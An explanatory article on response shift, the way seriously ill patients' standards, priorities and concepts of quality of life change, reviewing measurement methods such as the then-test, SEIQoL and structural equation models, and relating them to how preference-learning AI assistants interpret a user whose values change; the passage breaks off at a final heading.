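# How AI assistants should interpret changes in seriously ill patients' values

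## What does it mean for a patient to reset their standards and priorities?

Response shift is a change in what a person's rating of their own health or life means. It happens when the person's internal standards, priorities or understanding of what they are rating change. Health researchers have studied it since the 1990s, mostly in people with serious or long-lasting illness, because it makes a person's earlier and later answers to the same question hard to compare. AI assistants that learn what their users want face the same difficulty when a user falls ill. What the user now says may reflect a lasting change of values, a passing state such as pain or fear, or only a new use of words.

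A hypothetical lawyer uses an AI assistant to manage her calendar, sort her mail and draft documents. Early on she told it that promotion came before everything else, and the software saved a note of this. Two years later she has advanced cancer, and one afternoon she tells the assistant that she only wants quiet days at home. The note is still on file the next morning, when a colleague invites her to join a large case. The assistant has to present the invitation as an opportunity, a disturbance, or something in between.

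### Good ratings from very ill people

Clinical researchers track how patients are doing with patient-reported outcome measures, questionnaires in which patients rate their own health, symptoms or quality of life. A common one in cancer care, the FACT-G, has 27 items on physical, social, emotional and functional well-being, and patients answer each on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very much"). Researchers score each area and compare the scores over time. The comparison is valid only if a patient who answers "quite a bit" in March and again in September means the same thing both times.

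Researchers came to doubt that assumption because some results looked wrong. Rapkin and Schwartz (2004) collected several in *Toward a theoretical model of quality-of-life appraisal*: people with severe chronic illnesses rated their quality of life as high as healthier people did, or higher, while relatives and health workers tended to underestimate it. Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) interviewed 153 people with disabilities for *The disability paradox*, and 54.3% of those with moderate to serious disabilities called their quality of life good or excellent.

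Locked-in syndrome is a hard test of whether patients can reset their standards, because it leaves them conscious but almost completely paralysed and unable to speak. Many communicate by eye movements. In *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome*, Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues (2015) asked patients in 2007 and again in 2013 to rate their present life from −5, the worst period they remembered, to +5, the best period before the syndrome. Of the 30 people who gave both scores, 21 reported a stable or better quality of life. However, the team had first written to 197 people, and those in despair may well have been less likely to reply.

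Results in advanced cancer are more mixed. In *Trajectories of Health-related quality of life in patients with Advanced Cancer*, Lee, Shafiq and colleagues (2022) used the FACT-G to follow 345 patients in Singapore through their last year of life. About 47% kept high scores overall, with slight declines in most areas and none in emotional well-being. Another 32% declined progressively, and the rest had low scores throughout or did badly in some areas only. So we can predict rather little from the lawyer's diagnosis about how she will rate her life.

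None of this proves that the ratings have changed their meaning. Lee and colleagues think that good palliative care may have spared many of their patients a steep decline. According to *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, healthy people who imagine a disability focus on what they would lose and underestimate how far people adapt. The paper says that patients using the rating scale differently cannot be the main reason their ratings differ from what healthy people expect. Both explanations can be true alongside response shift, and the contribution of each can vary between patients. An AI assistant that treats a dying user's contented remark as merely a different use of words would make the same mistake as the healthy people who underestimate adaptation.

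### Three changes behind one answer

In *Integrating response shift into health-related quality of life research*, Sprangers and Schwartz (1999) gave the working definition that most later researchers started from. They attributed changes in the meaning of a person's self-rating to changes in that person's internal standards, values, or conception of quality of life.

*Recalibration* is a change in the internal standard a patient uses to rate something. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a patient who rates chronic back pain at 5 out of 10, where 10 is the worst pain imaginable. The patient then suffers renal colic, the acute pain that a kidney stone can cause, and afterwards rates the back pain at 3. The back pain is the same, but the colic has changed the patient's idea of the worst pain imaginable.

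*Reprioritization* is a change in how much different parts of life matter to a person. *Response shifting* (Schick-Makaroff, Davey and colleagues, 2026), which brings together 14 interview studies, describes it among people who had received stem-cell transplants. In that group, 57% said that different things now mattered to their quality of life. Work, money, physical appearance and a tidy house had become less important, while family, friends and small pleasures such as being in the garden had become more important. The lawyer's remark, taken at face value, is an example of reprioritization.

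*Reconceptualization* is a change in what a person thinks a concept includes. For example, someone who has lived through a depressive disorder may come to count exhaustion as part of mental health, though they used to think of it as physical. If they answer a questionnaire about their "mental health" before and after this change, their two answers will be about different things.

In interviews, these changes are much harder to separate. Six of the 14 studies linked reconceptualization with reprioritization, but the researchers disagreed about how the two relate. One team thought patients' new concept of quality of life settled as they finished reordering their priorities, while another thought the new priorities helped shape the new concept. Transplant patients struggled to say whether their idea of quality of life had changed. Patients occasionally state a change explicitly, as when one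 with lung cancer told an interviewer, "I already told you that I would change my standards," but an assistant cannot count on users to do so.

### From management training to medicine

The distinctions come from management research. In 1976 Robert Golembiewski, studying what self-reports reveal about programmes of organisational change, separated three kinds of change, which Vanier's supplement to *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* sets out. In alpha change, the level of what is being measured changes while the respondent's scale and definition of it stay fixed. In beta change, the respondent has also recalibrated part of the scale. In gamma change, the respondent has redefined what is being measured. Health researchers later equated beta change with recalibration and divided gamma change into reprioritization and reconceptualization. Golembiewski also held that researchers must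 rule out gamma change and allow for beta change before interpreting a difference in scores as alpha change, which is still sound advice.

The term "response shift" came from education. In 1979 George Howard and colleagues evaluated an Air Force communication workshop meant to make people less dogmatic, but participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards. *A Review of the Retrospective Pretest* (Nimon and Allen, 2007) reports that the researchers then interviewed the participants, who explained that the workshop had changed their view of how dogmatic they had been to begin with. Howard's team ran the workshop again with two groups. One group gave ordinary before-and-after ratings, which showed no difference. The other group rated their earlier selves only after the workshop, by their present standards (a method now called the then-test), and 71% reported having become less dogmatic.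 Howard used "response shift" to mean only recalibration.

Sprangers and Schwartz applied the idea to medicine and built a causal model around it. The model begins with a *catalyst*, a change in health, which for the lawyer is her cancer. *Antecedents* are her more or less stable characteristics, such as temperament, and they influence how she responds. *Mechanisms* are what she then does and thinks to cope, such as comparing herself with other patients on the ward, leaning on her family and reordering her goals. These can bring about a response shift, which affects how good her life seems to her. The model also has a feedback loop, in which she tries the same or other ways of coping if her life still seems poor. The loop is meant to explain how patients' ratings of their lives can hold steady while their health gets worse.

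Five years later, Rapkin and Schwartz (the latter a co-author of the model) pointed out that the model is circular. It treats reordering one's goals as a mechanism and a change in values as a response shift, so a researcher who asks patients about their goals could classify the same answer as either. To address this, they looked at what people do when they answer a question. A person decides what the question is about, recalls relevant experiences, compares these with a standard, and combines the results into one answer. A change in what the question is about corresponds to reconceptualization, and a change in the standard corresponds to recalibration. Reprioritization affects which experiences come to mind and how much each counts. An assistant can ask about each of these steps. For example, if a patient calls her week bearable, it can ask what she is comparing it with.

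Vanier and colleagues, who belonged to an international working group of 26 researchers, started from the gap between a score and the thing scored. *Observed change* is the change in a person's scores. *Target change* is the change in what the scores are meant to measure. Response shift occurs when target change does not fully explain observed change. They write this as

ψ₁(observed change | target change) ≠ ψ₂(observed change | target change, other variables)

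where each ψ is the distribution of observed changes, given whatever stands after the bar. Suppose we know exactly how much a patient's pain has changed, and ask what change in score to expect. If some further fact alters the expectation, there is response shift. For the back-pain patient the target change is zero, the observed change is −2, and the further fact is the renal colic.

The revised definition treats recalibration, reprioritization and reconceptualization as explanations of how response shift can arise, whereas the 1999 definition made them part of response shift itself. It also no longer counts coping that really improves a life as response shift. If the lawyer learns to enjoy being at home and her days go better, what the score is meant to measure rises along with the score, so no gap opens between them.

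Vanier and colleagues acknowledge that the revision is in tension with testimony from disabled people, who argue that coping transforms what a good life or good functioning is for them. Rapkin and Schwartz (2021) replied in *What should progress in response-shift research look like?* that how to reconcile the competing definitions was still an open question. Other researchers have proposed dropping the term altogether.

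An assistant is trying to find out what the lawyer wants, so a change in her priorities is what it most needs to notice. A research team comparing her quality of life before and after treatment has to treat the same change as a complication, because the two totals no longer weigh the same things in the same way.

### How an assistant learns what someone wants

A preference-learning assistant is an AI system that infers what a user wants from their statements, choices and ratings, and uses those inferences in later answers or actions. It can get this information in several ways, each of which leads to a different kind of error when the user changes.

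The simplest record is the conversation itself. A language model composes each reply from the text it receives, which normally includes the user's earlier messages in that conversation. When the lawyer types that she only wants quiet days, that sentence can influence every later reply in the conversation. Once the conversation ends or grows too long for the model to process in full, the sentence has no further effect unless the software has saved it.

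Many assistants therefore store memories, short notes that the software saves and adds to the model's input in later conversations. "Promotion comes first" is such a note. It may have no date, and it probably doesn't record her mood or circumstances when she said it. A newer note about quiet days can appear beside it, with nothing to indicate which one still applies.

The remaining route is training on ratings. Developers ask people which of two answers is better, or collect approvals and complaints from users. From these they fit a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes by how much people want them, and then adjust the model so that it tends to produce higher-scoring answers. Most such training pools many people's judgments, so it shapes the assistant's general habits more than its picture of any one lawyer, although developers can also fit a reward function to a single user. This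 training usually relies on the same assumption that caused trouble with the questionnaires, that a given rating means the same thing whenever a person gives it.

### What each shift should change

A numerical example shows why the kinds of shift call for different updates. Suppose the lawyer rates her work, home life and physical comfort each week from 0 to 10. She multiplies each rating by how much that area matters to her, adds the results, and then chooses her own word or number to describe the total. Before her illness, the weights were 0.6 for work and 0.2 each for home and comfort. A week in court that scores 8 for work, 3 for home and 4 for comfort totals 6.2. A week at home that scores 1, 8 and 6 totals 3.4, so she strongly prefers the week in court.

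Reprioritization changes the weights. If work falls to 0.1 while home rises to 0.5 and comfort to 0.4, the week in court comes to 3.9 and the week at home to 6.5. The order has reversed, although neither week has changed. If this has happened to her, the note about promotion is out of date, and an assistant that still presents the large case as good news is acting on priorities she no longer has.

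Recalibration changes how a patient labels her weeks, but not how much weight she gives each part of them. She might now call a week that totals 6.2 "a good week" where she once called it "so-so". As long as she applies the new standard to every week, her order of preference stays the same, and the assistant's plans should too. But the assistant should interpret her words differently. If she used to rate her pain at 5 and now rates it at 3, the assistant shouldn't conclude from that alone that the pain has eased and start filling her afternoons with calls.

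In reconceptualization, the list of things that make a week good changes. The patient's list may now include getting her papers in order so that her children will not have to. That doesn't fit under work, home or comfort, so the assistant will not discover it by estimating more carefully how much she values those three. It has to ask a new question, preferably an open one, such as what would make this a good week.

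In one of the studies that Schick-Makaroff and colleagues reviewed, men treated for prostate cancer left out urinary, bowel and sexual problems when they answered general questions about their health, because they did not regard these as health. When interviewers asked about the problems specifically, the men reported them without hesitation. Schick-Makaroff and colleagues class this as an alternative explanation to response shift, but it still means that a general question about health can miss problems the patient does not consider part of their health.

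The lawyer's sentence fits all of these readings. She may now care more about home than about court. She may be as ambitious as ever but, after a month of emergency admissions, use "quiet" to mean what she used to call a normal week. Or "home" may now include the two cases she loves, which she intends to keep running from her bed.

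## How do researchers tell a changed standard from a changed condition?

Vanier and colleagues point out that patients' self-ratings cannot be checked against a more accurate measure, because each patient is their own standard. If a patient's fatigue score stays the same through months of chemotherapy, we cannot tell from the scores alone whether she is as tired as before or has become more tired and got used to it.

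Researchers therefore compare the scores with other evidence. They may ask the patient to rate her earlier health again, ask her to rate a fixed description of someone else's health, interview her, or look for patterns in the answers of several hundred people. In *Critical examination of current response shift methods*, Sébille, Lix and colleagues (2021) compared 11 such methods and found that each one depends on assumptions and that other things could produce the same result.

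### Rating the past a second time

The simplest method is the then-test, which George Howard's team used in its Air Force study. After treatment, the patient rates her present state and then, on the same day, rates her earlier state again without trying to remember her old answers. Because she makes both ratings on the same day, she should be applying the same standard to both.

Marmura, Getgood and Bryant (2026), in *Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes*, used the method with 171 people who had knee-ligament surgery. They calculated

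unadjusted change = score after treatment − score before treatment

adjusted change = score after treatment − re-rated score before treatment

recalibration = adjusted change − unadjusted change

The last line comes to the same thing as the original rating of the past minus the new one.

Suppose a patient rates her fatigue at 60 out of 100 before chemotherapy, where a higher score means more fatigue, and at 60 again afterwards. The unadjusted change is 0, so the treatment seems not to have tired her. On the then-test, she re-rates her earlier fatigue at 45. The adjusted change is 60 − 45 = +15, and the recalibration is 15 − 0 = 15. On this reading, she has become considerably more tired, but her score stayed the same because she now has to be more tired before she rates her fatigue at 60.

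The same three numbers could arise if her standard hasn't changed but she misremembers how she felt before treatment. If she has forgotten the worst afternoons, she is rating an easier month than the one she had.

She may also be reasoning from a belief about how she must have changed, which psychologists call an implicit theory of change. She knows how tired she is now and that chemotherapy tires people, so she concludes that she was less tired before and writes down 45.

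Effort justification is the tendency to value a goal more because of what one gave up to reach it. *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data*, a paper on life-satisfaction surveys, describes an ambitious lawyer who makes partner, finds the job disappointing and convinces himself that it is excellent. In medicine, effort justification usually makes the past look worse, so it would push a re-rating of past fatigue above 60, not below. Suppose instead that the scores 60, 60 and 45 measure energy, where higher is better, and the patient has just finished a gruelling exercise programme. She wants the programme to have been worth it, so she re-rates her earlier energy as 45. The formulas give a gain of 15 and a recalibration of 15, although neither her energy nor her standard has changed.

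Whether a treatment appears to have worked can depend on which of these explanations researchers accept. Ring, Höfer and colleagues (2005), in *Response shift masks the treatment impact on patient reported outcomes (PROs)*, studied people without teeth who received dentures. The dentures improved patients' quality of life when the baseline was how patients later re-rated their lives before treatment, but had no effect when it was the rating they had given at the time. The researchers preferred the first result because getting dentures is a memorable event and only three months had passed. They acknowledged that patients might have rated their earlier lives lower in retrospect because they expected good dentures to help.

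*Assessment of two different types of bias* provides some evidence of how strong such expectations are. After a course, medical students re-rated their earlier performance. Those who could compare their past and present ratings directly rated their earlier performance slightly lower than the other students did, as we would expect if they believed they had learned a lot and wanted the ratings to show it. The effect on the measured gain was only about 1.4%, but patients finishing chemotherapy have much more at stake than students finishing a course, so the effect could be larger for them.

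Taminiau-Bloem, Schwartz and colleagues (2015), in *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases*, tested the then-test's assumptions by asking 24 people with cancer to think aloud as they answered seven questionnaire items before radiotherapy and again on the last day of treatment. On the last day, patients rated their present state and then their earlier one. These two ratings shared a standard of comparison less often than ratings made weeks apart, the opposite of what should happen if the then-test works as intended. There were 83 mismatched standards between the two same-day ratings and 70 between the ratings before and after treatment. Patients also recalled their earlier state poorly. Only 60 of 162 answers about the past referred to the same period and described it in the same way as the patient's original answer.

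These counts may overstate the then-test's problems. A woman of 59 with gynaecological cancer rated her present quality of life 3 out of 7, comparing it with her life before the illness. She then rated the week before treatment 7, comparing it with how she felt now. The researchers recorded a change of standard, but conceded that she was arguably doing what the then-test requires, judging the past from the present. They also counted a mismatch when a patient had ignored the questionnaire's one-week time frame on the first occasion and followed it on the second. Still, some patients clearly inferred their earlier state from their present one instead of remembering it, and a then-test score cannot show which a patient has done.

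*Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change* (2010), a study of older hospital patients, was the first to adjust then-test results for recall bias, and concluded that this bias probably affects such ratings. Some researchers have suggested testing patients' memory by asking what score they originally gave. Sprangers, Sawatzky and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the syntheses on definition, theory, and methods*, doubt that this check is sound. A patient whose standard has changed may be unable to recall an answer she gave under the old one, so the response shift may itself cause the memory error.

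Marmura and colleagues compared the scores knee patients gave before surgery with their re-ratings one and two years later. Agreement ranged from 0.27 to 0.58 across the questionnaires, where 1 is perfect. Shifting standards would lower agreement, but so would forgetting. The then-test is therefore weak evidence on its own that a patient's standard has changed, though it is a reasonable way to learn how much she now feels she has changed.

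### Letting patients choose what to rate

In the Schedule for the Evaluation of Individual Quality of Life (SEIQoL), patients name the five areas of life that matter most to their quality of life and mark how each is going on a line from worst to best possible. They then divide 100 points among the five according to importance. The overall score is the sum of each area's rating multiplied by its share of the points. When patients repeat the exercise months later, shifting points between areas suggests reprioritization, and naming different areas suggests reconceptualization.

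The SEIQoL alone cannot detect recalibration, because a higher mark for family life could mean either that things at home have improved or that the patient now expects less. Ring and colleagues therefore added a then-test in their denture study.

Because the points must add up to 100, its measure of importance can also show a change in areas that matter to the patient as much as before. Suppose the lawyer gives 40 points to work, 20 each to family and health, and 10 each to friends and money. Work then becomes half as important to her and nothing else changes. That leaves 20 points to redistribute, and if she keeps the areas in proportion, she now gives 25 each to work, family and health and 12.5 each to friends and money. Family has gained 5 points, although she cares about it as much as before. Asking patients to rate the importance of each area separately avoids this problem, but they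 can then rate everything as very important.

A new list of areas can also mislead researchers. Patients may forget an area they named last time, or leave it out because it has stopped causing trouble. They may also use a broader or narrower term for the same thing, such as "my children" in March and "family" in September. Researchers can show them the earlier list and ask whether it still holds, but this may steer the answer.

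The Patient-Generated Index is similar to the SEIQoL but focuses on illness. As *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* (Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues, 2023) describes it, patients name up to five areas of life that their disease affects and one that it doesn't affect. They rate each area from 0 (the worst they can imagine) to 10 (how they would like it to be). They then distribute 12 tokens, giving more to the areas most in need of improvement. Each area adds its rating times its share of the tokens to the total, so an area rated 3 with four tokens adds 3 × 4/12 = 1.

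Tokens measure how much a patient needs an area of life to improve, which can change even when the area's importance to her does not. Researchers nonetheless interpret a change in tokens as reprioritization. A patient with bad pain and poor sleep might put six tokens on pain and two on sleep, then move most of her tokens to sleep once a new drug controls the pain. Freedom from pain matters to her as much as before, but she no longer needs more help with it. Because SEIQoL points measure importance, a change in them is better evidence of changed values than a change in tokens.

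### Rating something that has not changed

Researchers also write vignettes, short descriptions of a hypothetical person's health, and have patients rate the same ones from poor to excellent on several occasions. Because the descriptions stay the same, if a patient's rating goes up, something about the patient has changed.

Sébille and colleagues list comparing a patient's ratings of the same vignette over time as a way to detect reprioritization. For example, a man who rates a description of incontinence more favourably after prostate surgery than before it may now give that problem less weight. But he could also just have become more generous with the word "good". Using two vignettes helps to separate these explanations. If one describes a busy, painful life and the other a quiet, comfortable one, a more generous rater should raise both ratings, while a rater with new priorities may put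 the two in a different order.

The vignette method assumes that people judge a stranger's health by the same standard as their own. That is doubtful, because healthy people often underestimate the quality of life with a disability. Patients also learn about a condition by having it, so a new rating may reflect better information rather than a change in values. Sprangers and colleagues recommend involving patients in writing the vignettes, so that the descriptions are at least relevant to them.

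Cantril's ladder can show whether the ends of a patient's rating scale have moved. The patient describes the best life she can imagine as rung 10 and the worst as rung 1, then places her present life on the ladder. At the next assessment she describes the two extremes afresh and marks where her old descriptions fall on the new ladder. If her old "worst" is now at rung 3 and her old "best" is still at 10, researchers can convert her old rating before comparing it with the new one. With a simple proportional conversion, an old 5 becomes about 6. The ladder would clearly show the changed standard of the back-pain patient who learned from a kidney stone how bad pain could be. A related method asks patients to rate their actual and ideal quality of life, and treats a change in the ideal as a change in standard.

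### Asking how a patient arrived at an answer

Researchers can also ask patients directly in semi-structured interviews, which combine prepared questions with follow-ups on what the patient says. To look for recalibration, they might ask whether "a good day" means something different to the patient now. For reprioritization, they ask whether some things have become more or less important, and for reconceptualization, whether "quality of life" has come to mean something else.

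Interviews can detect changes that do not appear in questionnaire scores. In the think-aloud study, a 48-year-old woman with breast cancer said at the end of radiotherapy that she was "a little" tired and that she had been "a little" tired before it. The questionnaire alone would have shown two identical answers, but she explained the current one by saying that she lost her energy after ten minutes of running, and the earlier one by saying that she had been tense and out of balance.

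According to Sprangers and colleagues, the interview is also the only method that can trace a result directly to a change in meaning. But patients must be able to reflect on how they think and put it into words, which very ill people may be unable to do. Like the then-test, the interview is also vulnerable to errors of memory and to patients' beliefs about change. Patients asked what has become more important may name something because the question seems to call for an answer. Sprangers and colleagues advise interviewers to ask open questions without judgement, and to treat inconsistencies as possibly meaningful.

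Kwon, Russell and colleagues (2022), in *Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement in Radiation Oncology*, show how this might work in a clinic with an invented patient, Bill. He rates his pain at 8 out of 10 before radiotherapy and 5 afterwards, but keeps mentioning discomfort. When his clinician asks about this, Bill compares the two scores and decides that the earlier pain should have been a 6. His improvement shrinks from 3 points to 1, with the other 2 due to recalibration, and the clinician offers to refer him to a pain specialist. The conversation brings out useful information that the scores alone would have hidden. As evidence of recalibration, though, it is no better than any other then-test, since Bill has both scores in front of him and his clinician has just remarked that they don't fit. Kwon and colleagues say that the clinician's questions are not necessarily the right ones to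 ask.

Rapkin and Schwartz call the four steps of answering a question *appraisal*, building on the psychologist Roger Tourangeau's work on survey responses. The think-aloud study has examples of each step. The woman with breast cancer changed her *frame of reference* when she took tiredness to mean lost energy in one answer and lost balance in the other. An example of *sampling of experience* is a man of 78 who thought of the daily drive to hospital when asked whether treatment interfered with his social life. Life before cancer was one of the *standards of comparison* that patients used. A man of 58 illustrated the last step, the *combinatory algorithm*, when he gave his health a 4 because he dwelt on what he could no longer do, although he had enjoyed visiting friends that week.

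Researchers first measured appraisal with largely open-ended questions, whose answers take a long time to code. They have since developed shorter, closed questionnaires, and *Cognitive appraisal processes and health* (2026) recommends a version with 28 items.

*Does response shift impact interpretation of change* describes how researchers use the answers. They first predict how much each patient's quality of life should have changed, given things like age and diagnosis. The difference between the prediction and what happened is the unexplained change. They then model it as

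unexplained change = a × health event + b × change in appraisal + c × (health event × change in appraisal) + error

If b differs from zero, changes in appraisal are associated with changes in quality of life that the standard predictors did not explain. This is called a direct response shift. If c differs from zero, appraisal alters how strongly the health event affects quality of life, which is called a moderated response shift. Suppose the model predicts that a group of patients' scores will fall by 10 points, but they fall by only 2. If the patients whose scores most exceed the prediction have also begun comparing themselves with others on the ward, the researchers infer a response shift.

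The causation could easily run the other way, since people who feel better may compare themselves more favorably. Sprangers and colleagues object more fundamentally that the questionnaires partly measure quality of life itself, because they cover things like health worries, goals and mood. A different score may therefore reflect a change in the patient's life rather than in how they answer questions. Patients also often fill in the appraisal questionnaire after several others, when it is unlikely to capture how they answered any particular item, and the analysis doesn't separate the three kinds of shift. The four-part account is useful for identifying what could have changed, but the questionnaires are a poor way to test whether it did.

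### Inferring a shift from the pattern of scores

In 2005 the methodologist Frans Oort proposed a method that requires no extra questions, only answers to the same questionnaire on at least two occasions. It uses structural equation modelling, a statistical technique for estimating things that nobody can observe directly from the way observable ones vary together. Researchers use it more than any other statistical approach to response shift. For each question or subscale, the model is

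score = intercept + loading × latent level + error

The *latent level* is the underlying health that several questions all measure. The *loading* is how much the score on a question rises when the latent level rises by one unit, and the *intercept* is the score we expect when the latent level is zero. The *error* covers everything else that affects the score.

*Using structural equation modeling to investigate change and response shift* (Verdam, Oort and Sprangers, 2021) explains the procedure with a questionnaire of nine items, three each for physical, mental and social health. Researchers first find a model that fits the answers on both occasions. Next they force all the intercepts and loadings to be the same before and after treatment. If the model now fits clearly worse, something other than health has changed, and they free the intercepts and loadings one at a time to find out where.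 A changed intercept counts as recalibration, because patients with the same underlying health now give a different score. A changed loading counts as reprioritization. A loading that appears or disappears altogether counts as reconceptualization, as when work relations become part of physical health. Finally, the researchers estimate the true change by comparing the latent levels, taking these shifts into account.

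A numerical example shows how much an average score can conceal. Suppose a group's intercept on one subscale rises from 50 to 54, the loading rises from 8 to 10, and the average latent level falls from 0 to −0.5. (Researchers set the starting level at 0 by convention.) The average score was 50 + 8 × 0 = 50 and is now 54 + 10 × (−0.5) = 49. It has fallen by a single point, which has three components:

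recalibration = 54 − 50 = +4

reprioritization = (10 − 8) × (−0.5) = −1

true change = 8 × (−0.5) = −4

We convert these to effect sizes by dividing by the standard deviation of the change scores, which is 20 here. The observed change is −0.05, which most researchers would dismiss as negligible. The true change is −0.20, a small but real decline by the usual convention. Recalibration of +0.20 offset that decline, and reprioritization contributed the remaining −0.05.

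In the statistical model, a loading measures how closely patients' answers to one set of questions follow their other answers. It doesn't directly measure how much something matters to them. In *Response shift after coronary revascularization*, Oreel, Nieuwkerk and colleagues (2021) studied patients before and after procedures to restore blood flow to the heart. The loading of the subscale on physical limits to work and daily activities rose, and the researchers interpreted this as the subscale becoming more "important" to the measurement of physical health. The rise may reflect a change in what the patients cared about, but it could also mean only that their work and physical health now rose and fell together more closely.

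Recalibration has a similar problem, because the model detects it by comparing one item with related items. Verdam, Oort and Sprangers (2015), in *Using structural equation modeling to detect response shifts and true change*, analysed the answers of 437 cancer patients before treatment and about four weeks after it began. The patients reported being less nervous, with an effect size of 0.36. The model attributed 0.30 of this to recalibration and only 0.04 to a true improvement in mental health, because the other mood items had hardly changed. But people are often nervous before their first chemotherapy or radiotherapy session and calmer once they know what it is like. If that happened here, the patients really were less nervous and meant the same thing by the word as before. Verdam and colleagues similarly note that a painkiller that doesn't improve other physical symptoms would look like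 recalibration of the pain item.

The method can also make the opposite error. It assumes that most items have kept their meaning, because it uses the stable ones as the reference for the rest. If patients became more generous in all their ratings, the scores would rise together and the model would count this as better health. It could therefore miss the kind of broad adjustment to illness that first made researchers suspicious of good ratings.

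The search also calls for judgement, because freeing the intercept for family relations may improve the fit exactly as much as freeing the one for friendships. Once researchers free either one, the other may no longer seem to have changed. Verdam and colleagues recommend trying the steps in different orders to see which shifts consistently appear, and they accept that researchers may reach different answers.

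The method also depends on an initial model that fits the data. Carlier, van Eeden and colleagues (2019), in *Testing for response shift in treatment evaluation of change in self-reported psychopathology*, reported reprioritization and reconceptualization, but no recalibration, among 206 psychiatric outpatients. They had set 0.95 as the minimum for one common index of fit, but their model scored 0.87 before treatment and 0.92 after it. When a model fits this loosely, it is hard to know whether the patients changed or the model was wrong from the start.

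Several other statistical methods look for mismatches of a different kind:

- Item response and Rasch models apply similar reasoning to single questions. They test whether it has become easier or harder to choose a given answer at the same level of health.
- Regression trees sort patients by what has happened to them medically and look for groups whose ratings moved the wrong way, such as patients who got sicker and reported feeling better. They treat the medical measure as free of error.
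- Mixed models predict each patient's score on three or more occasions and follow the gap between prediction and answer. A gap that changes over time suggests a shift, but so might cognitive decline.
- Relative importance analysis and random forests rank areas of life by how well they distinguish two groups of patients or predict an overall rating. A new ranking counts as reprioritization, with the same reservations as a changed loading.

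### From groups to a single patient

Sébille and colleagues concluded that no method is best in all situations, and that it was too early to recommend particular methods for particular uses. Running several methods on the same data doesn't show which is best, because nobody knows whether a response shift took place. They suggest simulations, in which researchers build a known shift into artificial data and see which methods find it. For studies of real patients, they advise researchers to predict what kind of shift should occur and in whom, and to include a comparison group. Sprangers and colleagues add that no existing quantitative method can prove that a change in meaning caused the result, so they want researchers to also interview at least some of the patients.

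Most of the methods also assume that the majority of patients shift in the same direction. If half of 100 patients now rate the same pain 10 points higher and the other half rate it 10 points lower, the average recalibration is zero. A researcher looking only at averages would report no change, even though every patient's standard had moved. Even if the average were 15 points, a given patient may have shifted by 40 points or not at all.

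Sprangers and colleagues identify which methods can show whether an individual patient has undergone a response shift.

| Method | What it can show | Can it classify individual patients? |
|---|---|---|
| Then-test | Recalibration | No |
| SEIQoL, Patient-Generated Index | Reprioritization, reconceptualization | Yes |
| Vignettes | Reprioritization | No |
| Semi-structured interview | All three kinds | Yes |
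| Appraisal questionnaires | A general effect | No |
| Structural equation model | All three kinds | No |
| Regression trees | Recalibration, reprioritization | Yes |
| Mixed models | A general effect, reprioritization | Yes |

The then-test gets a "no", even though the fatigue example produced a recalibration score for one woman, because one person's score could reflect either a new standard or a bad memory. Marmura and colleagues did classify their knee patients one by one, counting a difference of 10 points or more as meaningful. Such a cut-off can exclude the smaller discrepancies that arise because nobody gives exactly the same answers about the past twice, but it cannot show what caused a 15-point difference in one person.

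An assistant deals with one person, but regression trees and mixed models can classify individuals only after researchers have fitted them to data from many patients. The remaining options are interviews and methods in which patients choose which areas of life to assess. A passing mood or a careless answer can easily distort the results of those methods, and Sprangers and colleagues think that only an interview might separate real change from such noise. A statistical model of several hundred cancer patients could give the assistant a rough idea of how often people in the lawyer's position come to care less about work, but the assistant would have to ask the lawyer to find out whether she does.

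## How common and how large are these shifts?

Sawatzky and colleagues found 150 quantitative studies, published in English before 2021, that followed people over time and looked for response shift in a patient-reported outcome measure. Researchers reported at least one shift in 130 of these studies (86.7%). But across the studies, researchers tested for 4,868 separate effects and found a shift in only 793 (16.3%).

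An effect here means the result of a single test, such as whether patients' standard for rating pain changed between admission and discharge. A study can run dozens of tests, because researchers can look for each kind of shift in each area of health. The average was 32 per study, and Sawatzky and colleagues counted a study as positive if any one of its tests found a shift. Suppose each test has a 16.3% chance of finding something and the tests are independent. A study with eleven tests then has a probability of

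1 − (1 − 0.163)¹¹ = 0.86

of finding at least one shift, so the two percentages are compatible. In reality the tests are not independent, because researchers run them on the same patients, but more tests still mean more chances to find something.

The same arithmetic makes the 86.7% a poor guide to how many patients changed, because the share of positive studies depends heavily on how many tests researchers ran. If nobody's standards had changed and each test had the usual 5% chance of a false alarm, a study with 32 independent tests would still have an 81% chance of reporting at least one shift. False alarms probably don't explain all the findings, since 5% of 4,868 is about 243 and researchers found more than three times that many.

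In 2024 Sawatzky and colleagues updated the review to include 173 studies. They removed overlapping groups of patients and adjusted for differences in study design. The average probability that a test would detect a shift was 0.20, close to the earlier figure.

### The size of the average shift

Researchers use an effect size called Cohen's *d*, the average shift divided by a standard deviation, to compare studies that use different questionnaires. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. In the 2023 review, most median values for recalibration were between 0.20 and 0.30, while those for reprioritization and reconceptualization rarely exceeded 0.15. If the standard deviation is 20 points on a 100-point scale, that is 4 to 6 points for recalibration and usually no more than about 3 for the other two. The average in the 2024 update was 0.30 across all kinds of shift.

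These figures probably overstate the typical shift. Sawatzky and colleagues recorded only the size of each shift, not its direction, so random ups and downs could not cancel out. In a group of 50 patients with no real shift, chance alone would typically produce a *d* of about 0.1. Small studies should therefore show larger shifts, as they did in the 2023 review, where the median recalibration was 0.26 in studies with fewer than 57 people and 0.15 in those with 255 to 410.

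Selective reporting also affects studies that use structural equation models. These studies seldom gave enough information to calculate the size of a shift. Of the 111 sizes available in 2023, 95.5% were for shifts the models had detected, although the models detected a shift in only about 8% of all tests. The median recalibration of 0.22 therefore mainly reflects shifts that were large enough to detect.

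Even a small shift can change a study's conclusion. In *Impact of response shift on change in patient-reported outcomes*, Verdam, Kwon and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 173 studies to see whether accounting for response shift would have changed the researchers' conclusions. They had enough information to judge 502 results. Adjusting for response shift altered the statistical significance or size category of the change, or a decision based on it, in 207 of them (41%). When the size category changed, the adjusted change was usually larger.

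Only 12 of the results (2%) would have led to a different decision, such as whether a treatment was worth paying for. In one of these, knee replacement met a cost-effectiveness threshold only after the researchers adjusted patients' earlier ratings. However, few studies considered decisions at all, so the true share could be higher. Most of the altered results came from the then-test, so some of the "corrections" may have added memory errors to scores that were already right.

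### Different methods, different answers

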